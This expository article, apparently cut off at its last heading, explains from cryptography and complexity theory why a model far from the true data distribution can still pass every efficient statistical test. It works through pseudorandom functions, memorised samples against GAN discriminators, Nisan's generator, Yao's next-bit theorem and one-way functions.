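# Can an incorrect model pass every efficient statistical test?

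## Tests, advantage and distance between distributions

A learned model is a computer program fitted to data to imitate the process that produced the data. A language model imitates human writing, an image generator imitates photographs, and a risk predictor imitates how patients recover or borrowers default. Developers rarely know the true process, so they judge a model by comparing its outputs with real data. A model may be far from the true process and still produce data that no practicable comparison can distinguish from real data. Cryptographers have studied this possibility since the early 1980s, because modern encryption depends on it. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to prediction and noted that a developer can learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection does not detect.

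A few terms recur throughout the subject. *Nature* is the customary name for the unknown process that produces the real data, and for the probability distribution that describes it. (The process need not be natural: for a language model, Nature is people writing.) The *model* is the learned distribution or predictor under comparison with Nature. A *sample* is one draw from either of them, such as a sentence, a picture, or a patient's record together with its outcome. A *test* is an algorithm that takes data of unknown origin and outputs 0 or 1. The *advantage* of a test A is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

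advantage of A = | Pr[A = 1 on data from Nature] − Pr[A = 1 on data from the model] |

To pass a test, a model has to make it output 1 about as often as Nature does, even if an output of 1 indicates a flaw. Suppose a test outputs 1 when a text contains a spelling mistake, and this happens for 30% of human texts and 2% of a model's texts. The test's advantage is 0.28, so the model fails even though its spelling is better.

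### The best possible test

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can have on one draw, with no limit on the time or memory the test uses. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same thing. Wichs and Kiffer (2017), in *Computationally secure cryptography*, give it alongside an equivalent formula, in which the sum runs over every possible piece of data x:

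TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The two definitions agree because a best test outputs 1 on exactly those x that are more likely under P than under Q. Suppose a town's days are sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model assigns them probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The formula gives ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. This test outputs 1 only on sunny days, so its advantage is 0.5 − 0.4, which is also 0.1.

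That distance is for one draw, and a test that receives many draws can have a larger advantage. If the days are independent, a test that receives 1,000 of them and outputs 1 when more than 450 are sunny has an advantage above 0.99. Nature gives about 500 sunny days and the model about 400, and chance typically moves either count by only about 15.

A test with an advantage of 0.3 proves that the distance is at least 0.3, but a test with no advantage proves very little about the distance unless there is reason to think the test is close to the best one. Estimates of the advantage also have sampling error. With 10,000 draws from each source, the standard error can be up to 0.007, so an evaluator cannot tell an advantage of 0.001 from none.

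### Efficient tests and negligible advantage

The best test may be impractical because it requires working out which data are more likely under Nature than under the model, and that computation could take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists therefore consider only *efficient* tests, which run in time at most polynomial in the length n of the data, such as n² or n⁵ steps but not 2ⁿ. An efficient test may also use random coin tosses.

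An advantage is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not. Wichs and Kiffer give the example of a quantity that equals 2⁻ⁿ for even n and ½ for odd n, which is not negligible because it never stays below even 1/n. If an event has negligible probability, an efficient procedure that repeats the experiment polynomially many times still has only a negligible chance of seeing it.

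Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test has negligible advantage between them. Formally, the definition compares two sequences of distributions, one pair for each length n. Goldreich (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness*, shows that this condition is strictly weaker than closeness in total variation. If the total variation distance between two distributions is negligible, no test of any kind has more than a negligible advantage, so they are computationally indistinguishable. But some distributions that are far apart in total variation are also computationally indistinguishable.

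Efficiently processing the data cannot separate two sources that no efficient test can separate. If a plot, a summary statistic or a trained classifier's score separated them, computing and inspecting it would itself be an efficient test.

Goldreich proves that if efficient programs can sample from two distributions and no efficient test can distinguish them with one draw, then no efficient test can distinguish them with any polynomial number of draws. The proof starts with a batch of m draws from one distribution and replaces them one at a time with draws from the other. A test that separates the first batch from the last must separate some pair of neighbouring batches, which differ in a single draw, with at least 1/m of its original advantage. Without the sampling condition, the result can fail, since there are pairs of distributions that efficient tests can separate with two draws but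 not with one.

The theory so far describes what happens as n grows, but a deployed model has a fixed size. For a fixed size, the useful statement is that no test running for at most t steps has an advantage above ε. Theorists mostly prefer the asymptotic version because they don't have to choose t and ε, but an evaluator needs specific values for both.

### How a predictor generates data

A predictor is a function p that gives each individual i a probability p(i) that some outcome occurs, such as survival for five years. It is hard to say what would make such a number correct, because a given patient lives through those five years only once. Dwork and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the predictor as a generative model of outcomes. The model draws an individual from the real population, then tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability p(i). This produces a record (i, outcome),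 which a test is meant to distinguish from real records. In the basic version, the test receives only the records; stricter versions also give it the predictions, query access to the predictor, or the predictor's code.

Let p*(i) be Nature's own probability that individual i has outcome 1. These probabilities may all be 0 or 1, in which case each individual's outcome is fixed. Real and generated records contain the same individuals in the same proportions, so only the outcomes can differ. An individual who makes up a share w of the population adds w·|p*(i) − p(i)| to the sum in the formula for outcome 1 and the same amount for outcome 0. The ½ in front of the sum cancels this doubling, so the total variation distance between real and generated records is the average of |p*(i) − p(i)| over the population.

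### An example with a secret key

Dwork and colleagues describe a Nature in which an outcome has probability 1 for half of the population and 0 for the other half, but no efficient observer can tell which half a person belongs to. For example, a function with a secret key could determine each person's half.

Let each person's record be a string x of 128 random bits. A random 128-bit key k is fixed before any data exist and never changes. A person's outcome is F(k, x), where F is a public function that anyone with the key can compute quickly. The model does not have the key and assigns everyone a probability of ½.

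F has to be a weak pseudorandom function. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) defines this as a keyed family of functions whose values at random inputs, all under one random key, are computationally indistinguishable from those of a truly random function at the same inputs. Nobody without the key can produce fresh records from this Nature, so Goldreich's theorem about extra draws does not apply, and the definition itself has to cover many records under one key.

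The average distance between the true probabilities and the predictions is ½, because every true probability is 0 or 1 and the model predicts ½ for each person. This is a large error for a predictor. If the outcome is whether a treatment works, someone with the key could treat exactly the patients who will benefit, but a doctor with only the model would have no reason to treat one patient rather than another.

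**Efficient tests without the key have almost no advantage.** Under the model, the outcomes in a test's m records are independent coin tosses. A truly random function would give outcomes with the same distribution unless a string x appeared twice, in which case the function would repeat its value, while the model's two outcomes would still be independent. Among m random strings of n bits, the chance of any repeat is at most m²/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 10⁻²⁷ for a million 128-bit strings. By the definition of F, replacing the truly random function with F changes the test's behaviour by at most a negligible ε. The test's advantage is therefore at most ε + m²/2ⁿ⁺¹.

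**Someone with the key needs only 20 records to tell the model from nature.** The test computes F(k, x) for each record and outputs 1 if every outcome matches the computed value. Nature's records always match. The model's match with probability ½ on one record and 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, on all 20. The test's advantage is therefore ½ with one record and about 0.999999 with 20.

The data contain enough information to expose the model even without the key. Someone with unlimited computing power could collect 148 records and try all 2¹²⁸ keys to see whether any fits. Under Nature, one key always fits. Under the model, each key fits with probability 2⁻¹⁴⁸, so the chance that any fits is at most 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻¹⁴⁸ = 2⁻²⁰, the same one in a million. But at a trillion keys per second, the search would take about 10¹⁹ years.

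| Test | Records | Work | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the outcome with the key | 1 | one evaluation of F | ½ |
| Compare all outcomes with the key | 20 | 20 evaluations of F | 1 − 2⁻²⁰ |
| Try every 128-bit key | 148 | up to 2¹²⁸ keys | at least 1 − 2⁻²⁰ |
| Any efficient test without the key | any polynomial number | polynomial | negligible |

The phrase "without the key" is necessary because, for any particular key, a short, fast program with that key written into it is an efficient test with an advantage of ½. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) handles this in its formal definition by including the draw of the key in the probability, so whoever designs the test has to commit to the test before the key is drawn. A good fast test therefore exists for each key, but nobody has a fast way to find it.

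No efficient learner can pick up the pattern that the model misses. Suppose that one trained on some of the records and then predicted fresh outcomes noticeably better than chance. Checking its hit rate would be an efficient test that distinguishes F from coin tosses, for which the rate would stay at one half, so F would not be pseudorandom. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the general form of this argument, which shows that any class of functions containing a pseudorandom family is hard to learn, whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. This holds even for some outcomes produced by a fairly simple process. In Qian's construction, where the outcomes are numbers modulo a prime instead of single bits, a modest neural network with two hidden layers can compute the outcomes, but no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples.

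The example assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved. Qian derives them from the presumed difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A proof with no assumptions would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported that this question was still open in December 2026.

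### Three readings of "passes every efficient test"

People use "pass every efficient statistical test" for at least three different requirements. Whether an incorrect model can meet the requirement, and under what assumptions, depends on which one they mean.

With a **fixed test family**, the evaluator chooses the tests, or a limit on their size, before the developer builds the model, and the developer may use more computation than any of the tests. Goldreich mentions families such as tests with very little memory, or tests that only check whether pairs of bits are independent, and warns that a generator that passes an ad hoc collection of tests may fail the next one. The model that assigns ½ to everyone will pass any list of tests that people draw up without the key. But the family of all programs of up to a million instructions probably includes the program with the key written in. If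 it does, the model fails, although nobody could identify the test it fails.

**All polynomial-time tests.** The evaluator may choose any polynomial-time test, not just one from a list, and the test may run much longer than the model. This is the standard of computational indistinguishability. The ½ model meets it if the assumption about F holds and Nature draws the key after the evaluator has chosen the test.

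Another reading allows **any test on a limited number of samples**, with no limit on computation. A search through all the keys can't expose the model with ten records, because an average of 2¹¹⁸ keys fit whatever outcomes the model produces, but it does with 148. A model can also pass under this reading and fail the polynomial-time standard. For example, if a model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.501, no test on 100 tosses has an advantage above 0.01, but a program that counts heads can tell the two apart given a few million tosses.

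## How a memorised sample fools a fixed family of tests

The model that gives everyone a probability of ½ fails any test family that includes a program with the secret key written in. A much cruder model can pass such a family. Its developer collects m real data points, and the model answers each request by returning one of them at random. The points came from Nature, so they all agree with the key. If m is large enough for the family, this memoriser passes every test in it, and the proof needs no unproved assumption.

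### How long the list must be

Take a single test A that reads one draw, and let a be the probability that it outputs 1 on a draw from Nature. On the model's output, A outputs 1 with a probability equal to the share of listed points on which A outputs 1. Its advantage is therefore |share − a|. A pollster who asks m random voters makes the same kind of error, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it is large:

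Pr[ |share − a| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²m)

Now suppose the family has N tests. The chance that the list misrepresents at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is 2N exp(−2ε²m). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With probability at least 1 − δ, a list of this length leaves every test in the family with an advantage of at most ε.

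There are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests that can be described in 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte of code, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of N. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 10,000 × ln 2 + ln 200, or about 6,937, and dividing by 0.005 gives 1.39 million points. If each point has 256 bits, the list takes up 44 megabytes. Tests twice as long would require a list about twice as long, and reducing ε to 0.01 would require 25 times as many points. Changing δ hardly matters, since reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million adds fewer than 2,000 points.

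The developer needs to know only how many tests there are, and does not have to understand Nature or see the tests. The guarantee covers all the tests at once, so an evaluator may read the whole memorised sample before choosing a test from the family, and the advantage will still be at most 0.05. The proof puts no limit on the tests' running time, so the family includes even a 10,000-bit program that spends 10¹⁹ years searching for keys, and the memoriser passes that test too.

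### How wrong the memoriser is

Suppose that every outcome has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ under Nature. A test that outputs 1 exactly when its input is on the list outputs 1 for every sample from the model, but for a sample from Nature it outputs 1 with probability at most m × 2⁻ᵏ. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − m × 2⁻ᵏ. If Nature produces uniformly random 256-bit strings, the distance falls short of 1 by about 10⁻⁷¹. With k = 40, when Nature may have as few as about a trillion outcomes, it falls short by at most about one in a million.

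Memorising works well when Nature has few outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes, 1.39 million draws would record their frequencies well, and the model's distance from Nature would be around 0.01. An evaluator who somehow ran all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests in the family and never found an advantage above 0.05 couldn't tell whether the model was this close to Nature or at a distance of almost 1.

### Neural networks as the tests

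Arora, Ge and colleagues applied this argument to learned generators in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces data, and the discriminator is trained to score real data higher than generated data. Training stops when the discriminator does no better than guessing. Researchers had assumed that the generator's distribution must then be close to the real one, which is true if the discriminator has unlimited size and unlimited data.

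A discriminator with p parameters (adjustable numbers) is a member of an infinite family, so the union bound doesn't apply directly. But a slight change in the parameters changes the scores only slightly, so a finite grid of networks can stand in for all of them. The number of networks in the grid grows exponentially with p, and its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to p. Arora and colleagues prove that a list of

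m ≥ c p log(Lp/ε) / ε²

real points is enough, where L limits how fast the scores can change with the parameters and c is a constant that they do not calculate. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵖ, no discriminator in the family then gives real data and replayed data average scores that differ by more than ε. Giving the discriminator many more real samples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

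Total variation distance is a harsh measure for continuous data such as sounds or images, because it equals 1 for every finite list, even one that contains a close neighbour of every possible image. So Arora and colleagues also use Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For a bell curve in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical draw has length about 1, a list of any polynomial size is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from the curve, so most real points are far from every point on the list.

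A neural network can replay a memorised sample. The paper combines many small generators, each of which outputs one fixed point, with a selector that picks one of them at random. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, about p² parameters are enough for such a network to pass every discriminator with p parameters, whatever Nature is. This proves that a generator can pass these discriminators without learning the distribution, but not that ordinary training produces one that does. The paper credits Trevisan and others (2009) and Gretton and others (2012) with similar results in pseudorandomness and model criticism.

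### What catches the memoriser

A larger test can contain the list. It is fast, since looking up a point in a sorted list of 1.39 million takes about 21 comparisons, and its advantage is almost 1. But it is about 355 million bits long, some 35,000 times the limit for the family. Any list of polynomial length fits in a test of slightly larger polynomial size, so no memoriser with such a list meets the polynomial-time standard if the evaluator may choose the test after seeing the list.

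An evaluator who has never seen the list can't write that test. If the evaluator commits to a test before the developer collects the list, and the test reads only one draw, its advantage is exactly zero on average over the possible lists. This is because the model returns a random member of a random sample from Nature, which is itself a draw from Nature.

Two draws are different, because they may be the same point. Among q draws there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/m, so the chance of at least one duplicate is approximately

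1 − exp(−q(q − 1)/(2m))

This is the birthday bound, which also explains why 23 people are more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. With m = 1.39 million, 1,400 draws contain 979,300 pairs and have a 51% chance of a duplicate, and 4,000 draws have a 99.7% chance. For Nature's 256-bit strings, the chance of a duplicate in 1,400 draws is below 10⁻⁷⁰. The test only has to sort the draws and compare neighbours, so its program is much shorter than 10,000 bits. It was outside the family because it reads 1,400 draws instead of one. (Researchers have used counts of duplicates to examine trained image generators as well.)

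Goldreich's theorem about extra draws doesn't guarantee that the memoriser will pass a test on many draws. The one-draw test in the theorem's proof might need up to 1,399 of the model's outputs written into it to fill the rest of the batch. That could take 358,000 bits, which is too long for the family. Its advantage might also be only 0.5/1,400, or about 0.0004, which is below the family's tolerance of 0.05. So a small advantage on one draw, which an evaluator might reasonably ignore, can become a large one when a test compares draws with each other.

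A developer who expects this can store a longer list. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for tests that read q draws at once, in which m/q replaces m. With a list 1,400 times as long, no 10,000-bit test on 1,400 draws has an advantage above about 0.051. The list would hold about 1.9 billion points and fill 62 gigabytes. But the evaluator could then expect a duplicate after about 52,000 draws, so a memoriser can pass only if the tests are limited in both their length and the number of draws they read.

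### When the number of samples is the limit

The memoriser's list is short, so duplicates quickly show that it is wrong. Other wrong models spread their probability so widely that no feasible number of draws would reveal the error, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

Suppose Nature is uniform over K outcomes and the model is uniform over a random half of them. The distance between the two distributions is about ½. As long as no outcome repeats, q draws from either source are q different outcomes in random order, so someone who doesn't know which half the model uses can't tell the two sources apart. The chance of a repeat is at most q²/K, so the advantage of any test without that knowledge is also at most q²/K. For 256-bit strings, K is 2²⁵⁶, and even 10³⁰ draws give an advantage below 10⁻¹⁶.

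Smaller errors take more draws to detect. Two draws from a uniform source coincide with probability 1/K, while two from a source at distance ε from uniform coincide with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/K. Among q draws, a uniform source gives about q²/(2K) coinciding pairs, and that count typically varies by about its square root, q/√(2K). The other source gives at least 4ε² × q²/(2K) extra pairs, but this excess is sure to exceed the random variation only when q is at least on the order of √K/ε². Paninski proved in 2008 that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

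For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 draws, which is often practical. For 256-bit strings, √K alone is 2¹²⁸. A source producing a trillion draws a second would take about 10¹⁹ years to supply that many.

Testing for uniformity is a special case of identity testing, the task of deciding whether draws come from a distribution the evaluator knows completely. Identity testing also takes on the order of √K/ε² draws in the worst case, but fewer if a small number of outcomes have most of the probability. If the evaluator has only samples from both Nature and the model, the test needs on the order of K^(2/3) draws for a fixed ε. These bounds apply to tests that must detect every model at distance ε. A particular bad model may fail after a few draws, but passing on far fewer than √K draws can't establish that the distance is small without some further assumption about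 the model.

### Nisan's generator and tests with little memory

No computer could store a random half of all 256-bit strings, so a usable model needs a short rule for producing its outputs. For one important family of tests, Nisan published such a rule in 1992, and it doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. The rule is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that the tests cannot reliably distinguish from a random one.

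The tests read the string once, bit by bit, and have little memory. *Taking Passes at NP Versus L* (2011) explains that such a test can recall an earlier bit only if it has kept that bit in memory. The test can still count the ones, measure the longest run of zeros or check how often one short pattern follows another.

Nisan's construction starts with a random block x and k random hash functions h₁, …, hₖ. Each has the form h(z) = az + b, with its own random a and b, in a finite field, a system of arithmetic in which adding, multiplying or dividing blocks always gives another block. The generator doubles its output k times:

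G₀(x) = x

Gᵢ(x) = Gᵢ₋₁(x) followed by Gᵢ₋₁(hᵢ(x))

The output therefore begins x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x)). With 512-bit blocks and 20 hash functions, a seed of 20,992 bits gives about 537 million bits. Almost none of the possible strings of that length can appear, so the distance from uniform is almost 1.

The second half of the output depends entirely on the first half and the hash functions. But a test with 32 bits of memory can be in only 2³² states at the midpoint, so it retains too little information about the first half to check this relation. For any given states at the start, middle and end, nearly every hash function makes the two halves behave almost as if they were independent. A union bound over all combinations of states and all the doublings extends this to every such test, and in this example it limits the advantage to far less than one in a million.

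Unlike the memoriser, Nisan's generator requires no stored sample. *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (Cheng and Wu, 2026) calls a generator *explicit* if it can be computed in memory proportional to the seed's length and in time polynomial in the lengths of the seed and the output. Nisan's generator is explicit, but it needs a longer seed than the memoriser. For 1,000-bit strings and tests with 1,000 memory states, a list of 2.8 billion random strings is enough for ε = 0.05, by the counting argument, and 32 random bits can pick one of them. In general, for strings of n bits and tests with log n bits of memory, picking from such a list takes a seed on the order of log n bits, while Nisan's generator takes one on the order of (log n)² bits.

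Nobody has closed this gap with an explicit generator. Cohen, Doron and Goldgraber (2026), in *A Forward–Backward Weight Analysis of INW for Permutation Branching Programs*, note that even for tests with only four memory states, no known construction has a seed shorter than the order of (log n)². They achieve a seed on the order of log n when every step of the test is reversible and both the number of states and ε are fixed. According to Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, a 1994 generator by Impagliazzo, Nisan and Wigderson with a seed on the order of (log n)² also fools somewhat stronger tests, which may return to each bit a constant number of times.

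In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that L = BPL. BPL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with logarithmic memory and random coin tosses, allowing occasional errors. L is the class of those that a program can solve with logarithmic memory and no coin tosses. An explicit generator with a logarithmic seed would have proved the two classes equal, because a program could try every seed and take the majority answer. This was only one possible approach, and Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* had surveyed others.

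OpenAI's proof took another route. Cohen and colleagues write that it seems to draw on weighted generators, which attach a number to each seed and allow some of those numbers to be negative. Nobody can draw samples with negative probabilities, so a weighted generator is not a model. The result does help an evaluator. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a program with logarithmic memory and no coin tosses can now calculate, to within any inverse polynomial, how often a given small-memory test would output 1 on truly random bits. The result gives a developer no new way to pass the test, and constructing an explicit generator with a logarithmic seed remains an open problem.

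Nisan's generator fails against a test with a little more memory. In the 512-bit example, the first four blocks are x, h₁(x), h₂(x) and h₁(h₂(x)), which contain two input-output pairs for h₁. These pairs determine a and b, just as two points determine a line. The test can then predict the sixth block by applying h₁ to the fifth. A truly random string would match that prediction with probability 2⁻⁵¹². This test needs only a few thousand bits of memory and a few operations on blocks.

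## How pseudorandom generators fool every polynomial-time test

Cryptographers want generators that, unlike Nisan's, withstand tests with far more time and memory than the generator uses. A *pseudorandom generator* in this stronger sense is an efficient program G that turns a random seed of m bits into a longer string of d bits. Every polynomial-time test must have a negligible advantage in distinguishing G's output from d truly random bits. For example, G might take m² steps and the test m¹⁰. The test may also contain all of G's code, because only the seed is secret.

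The output is still very far from uniform. Each seed gives one string, so at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᵈ possible strings can ever appear. Take the test that outputs 1 exactly when some seed produces its input. It outputs 1 on everything G produces, but on a truly random string it does so with probability at most 2ᵐ/2ᵈ. Therefore

TV(G's output, uniform) ≥ 1 − 2^(m−d)

With a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output, the distance is within 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, of 1. Exhaustive search for the seed would detect this difference, but Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* gives it as an example of a test that takes an unrealistic amount of time. For 128 bits, it takes as long as the earlier search for the secret key.

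Nature rarely produces uniform bits, but a generator can help to imitate other sources too. Suppose an efficient program S samples from Nature by tossing d coins and computing an outcome from them. Replacing the coins with G's output gives a new model. Running S on a string and then applying an efficient test is itself an efficient test of the string, so any efficient test that distinguished the model from Nature would also let us distinguish G's output from coin tosses. The model has at most 2ᵐ different outcomes, so if every outcome has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ under Nature, the model's distance from Nature is at least 1 − 2^(m−k), by the same calculation as for the memoriser. Therefore, if good generators exist, every sufficiently varied Nature that an efficient program can sample has an incorrect model that passes every efficient test.

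### From next-bit prediction to every efficient test

Nobody can run every efficient test, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that it is enough to consider tests that predict the next bit. A source of d-bit strings is *next-bit unpredictable* if, at every position, no efficient algorithm can read the preceding bits and guess the next one with probability noticeably above ½. Any such source is computationally indistinguishable from uniform. The converse is easy to prove, since checking a predictor's guesses is an efficient test.

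The proof turns a successful test into a predictor. Suppose the probability that a test A outputs 1 is ε higher on G's output than on a random string. Let Hᵢ be a string that starts with the first i bits of G's output and continues with d − i coin tosses. H₀ is entirely random, and H_d is G's output. The d steps from H₀ to H_d together raise this probability by ε, so at least one step, from Hᵢ₋₁ to Hᵢ, raises it by at least ε/d. That step only replaces the coin toss in position i with the i-th bit of G's output.

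The predictor reads the first i − 1 bits, tosses coins for all the others and runs A on the result. If A outputs 1, the predictor's guess for bit i is the bit it tossed there, and otherwise the opposite bit. Let p and q be the probabilities that A outputs 1 on Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ. If the tossed bit happens to match G's, the string is a draw from Hᵢ, and A outputs 1 with probability q. This happens half the time, so for the overall probability to be p, A must output 1 with probability 2p − q when the tossed bit is wrong. The predictor's success rate is therefore

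½q + ½(1 − (2p − q)) = ½ + (q − p) ≥ ½ + ε/d

For 256-bit strings and a test with an advantage of 0.1, the theorem promises a predictor that is right 50.04% of the time. An evaluator would need millions of strings to confirm such a small edge. So a few predictors that do no better than chance in a trial of ordinary size don't rule out a good test, although a proof that every efficient predictor has a negligible edge would. (A similar link holds for language models, which produce text one token at a time.)

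### From one sample to many

The proof of Goldreich's theorem about extra draws also replaces one piece at a time. Suppose a test A has advantage ε in distinguishing between q draws from Nature and q draws from the model. The following steps turn A into a test B that reads only one draw, z.

1. Choose a position i between 1 and q at random.
2. Fill the positions before i with fresh draws from the model, and those after i with fresh draws from Nature.
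3. Put z in position i, run A on the batch and output whatever A outputs.

If z comes from the model, the batch has i model draws followed by q − i real ones. If z comes from Nature, the batch has one fewer model draw. The average change from replacing a real draw with a model draw is the total change divided by q, so B's advantage is ε/q. If producing a draw takes s steps and no test of t + qs steps has an advantage above δ on one draw, then no test of t steps has an advantage above qδ on q draws. With δ = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a million draws, this limit is about 2⁻⁶⁰.

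An evaluator with no program for Nature can use real data collected earlier. A generator is easier to sample from than the memoriser, because anyone with G's code can run it on new random seeds without knowing a secret list.

Counting duplicates, which detects the memoriser after 1,400 draws, also works on a generator eventually. With 128-bit seeds, a repeated seed becomes more likely than not after about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ draws. At a trillion draws per second, this would take about eight months and 700 exabytes of storage. That is far less work than searching through all the seeds, but it still grows exponentially with the seed's length.

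### Building generators from one-way functions

No one has proved that any particular program is a pseudorandom generator in this sense. Cryptographers instead derive generators from the simpler assumption that one-way functions exist. A function f is *one-way* if an efficient program can compute it, but every efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, since no published algorithm can recover the primes from their product in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

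According to Levin, Blum and Micali discovered the first such generators in 1982, assuming that raising a number to a power modulo another is one-way. The later version by Goldreich and Levin is easier to describe. Let f be a one-way permutation, so that every n-bit string is the image of exactly one n-bit string. Choose random n-bit strings x and r, and let b be 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the positions where r has a one, and 0 otherwise. The seed is x and r, which together have 2n bits, and the output is f(x), r and b, which have 2n + 1. The first 2n bits of the output are exactly uniform because f is a permutation. Goldreich and Levin proved that any efficient method for guessing b from f(x) and r noticeably better than chance would give an efficient method for recovering x. Since f is one-way, b is therefore unpredictable, and by Yao's theorem the whole output passes every efficient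 test. Applying f again to f(x) gives another such bit, and repeating this gives any polynomial number of them.

*A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) notes that the existence of one-way permutations is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. If f is not a permutation, f(x) may be non-uniform in a way that a test could detect. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) overcame this problem by showing how to build a generator from any one-way function. Conversely, any pseudorandom generator G is itself a one-way function, because an algorithm that found seeds would distinguish G's output, which has a seed, from random strings, which almost never do.

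The general construction requires a very long seed. Holenstein, in *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, gives a seed length on the order of n⁸ bits for an n-bit one-way function. For n = 128, n⁸ bits is 9 petabytes. For functions that satisfy a stronger security requirement, Holenstein reduces the order to n⁴(log n)², or about 1.6 gigabytes for n = 128 if constants are ignored. Engineers therefore use functions designed for speed and trust them because attacks on them have failed. AES-128, a widely used cipher, encrypts blocks of 128 bits under a 128-bit key. Encrypting the numbers 1 and 2 under a random key turns that 128-bit seed into 256 bits, and no one has published a practical test that distinguishes them from random bits.

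The secret-key example used a weak *pseudorandom function*, which has to look random only at random inputs. The strong version also withstands tests that query the function at inputs of their choice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built the strong version from one-way functions. Their method uses a generator that doubles its seed:

- Start with the key k and apply the generator to get two halves.
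- If the first bit of x is 0, keep the left half, and if it is 1, keep the right half.
- Apply the generator to that half and repeat for each remaining bit of x.

For 128-bit inputs, this defines 2¹²⁸ values, each of which can be computed with 128 applications of the generator. The answers to a test's q queries depend on at most 128q applications. Replacing their outputs one at a time with truly random strings shows that the test's advantage is at most 128q times the best advantage an efficient test can have against the generator. The secret-key example therefore works if any one-way function exists, even if the lattice problems that Qian relies on are easy.

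### If one-way functions do not exist

One-way functions are both necessary and sufficient for efficient programs to sample two distributions that are far apart yet computationally indistinguishable. Håstad and colleagues proved sufficiency by building a generator from any one-way function, since the generator's output and the uniform distribution are such a pair. Goldreich proved necessity in 1990 by constructing a generator from any such pair.

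A direct argument shows what the test would be. Let f take a bit and some coin tosses, and run Nature's sampling program on the coins if the bit is 0 and the model's if it is 1. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can find not just some input that leads to a given outcome x but a nearly random one among all such inputs. (Impagliazzo and Luby proved this in 1989.) The test runs that algorithm on x and outputs 1 if the bit it finds is 0. This happens with probability P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), where P is Nature and Q the model, so the test's advantage, apart from a small error in the inversion, is

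½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x)) ≥ TV(P, Q)²

A model at distance 0.5 would fail with an advantage of about 0.25 or more, and a majority vote over many inversions would bring the advantage close to 0.5. In such a world, every model far from Nature would fail an efficient test, provided that efficient programs could sample both. (Strictly, the inversion might work only for infinitely many data lengths instead of all of them.)

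This test requires the code that samples Nature, which an evaluator usually lacks. But without one-way functions, learning also becomes easier. *Universal extrapolation* means reading the first part of an efficient process's output and producing a continuation with nearly the right probabilities. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that this can be done efficiently exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Hirahara and Nanashima extended the idea in 2023 to a stream of observations from an unknown process. After a number of observations polynomial in the length of the process's description, their learner predicts nearly as well as someone who knows the process. The guarantee is average-case, so the learner may fail on rare, unusually hard processes. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes the converse, that one-way functions rule out such a learner even if it is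 allowed errors of constant size.

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. A short program containing a generator's code and seed can print a million bits of the generator's output, but almost certainly no short program can print a million random bits. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for a noticeable share of random strings.

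Impagliazzo described five possible worlds in 1995, which Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains for general readers. In Algorithmica, P equals NP. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but hard instances are difficult to find. Pessiland has plenty of hard instances, but nobody can efficiently produce them together with their solutions. A one-way function f makes this possible, because anyone can choose x and compute f(x). One-way functions exist only in Minicrypt and in Cryptomania, which also has public-key encryption. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) points out that some quantum cryptography might survive without one-way functions, including a quantum version of a pair of distributions that are far apart but that no efficient test can distinguish.

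### Whether one-way functions exist

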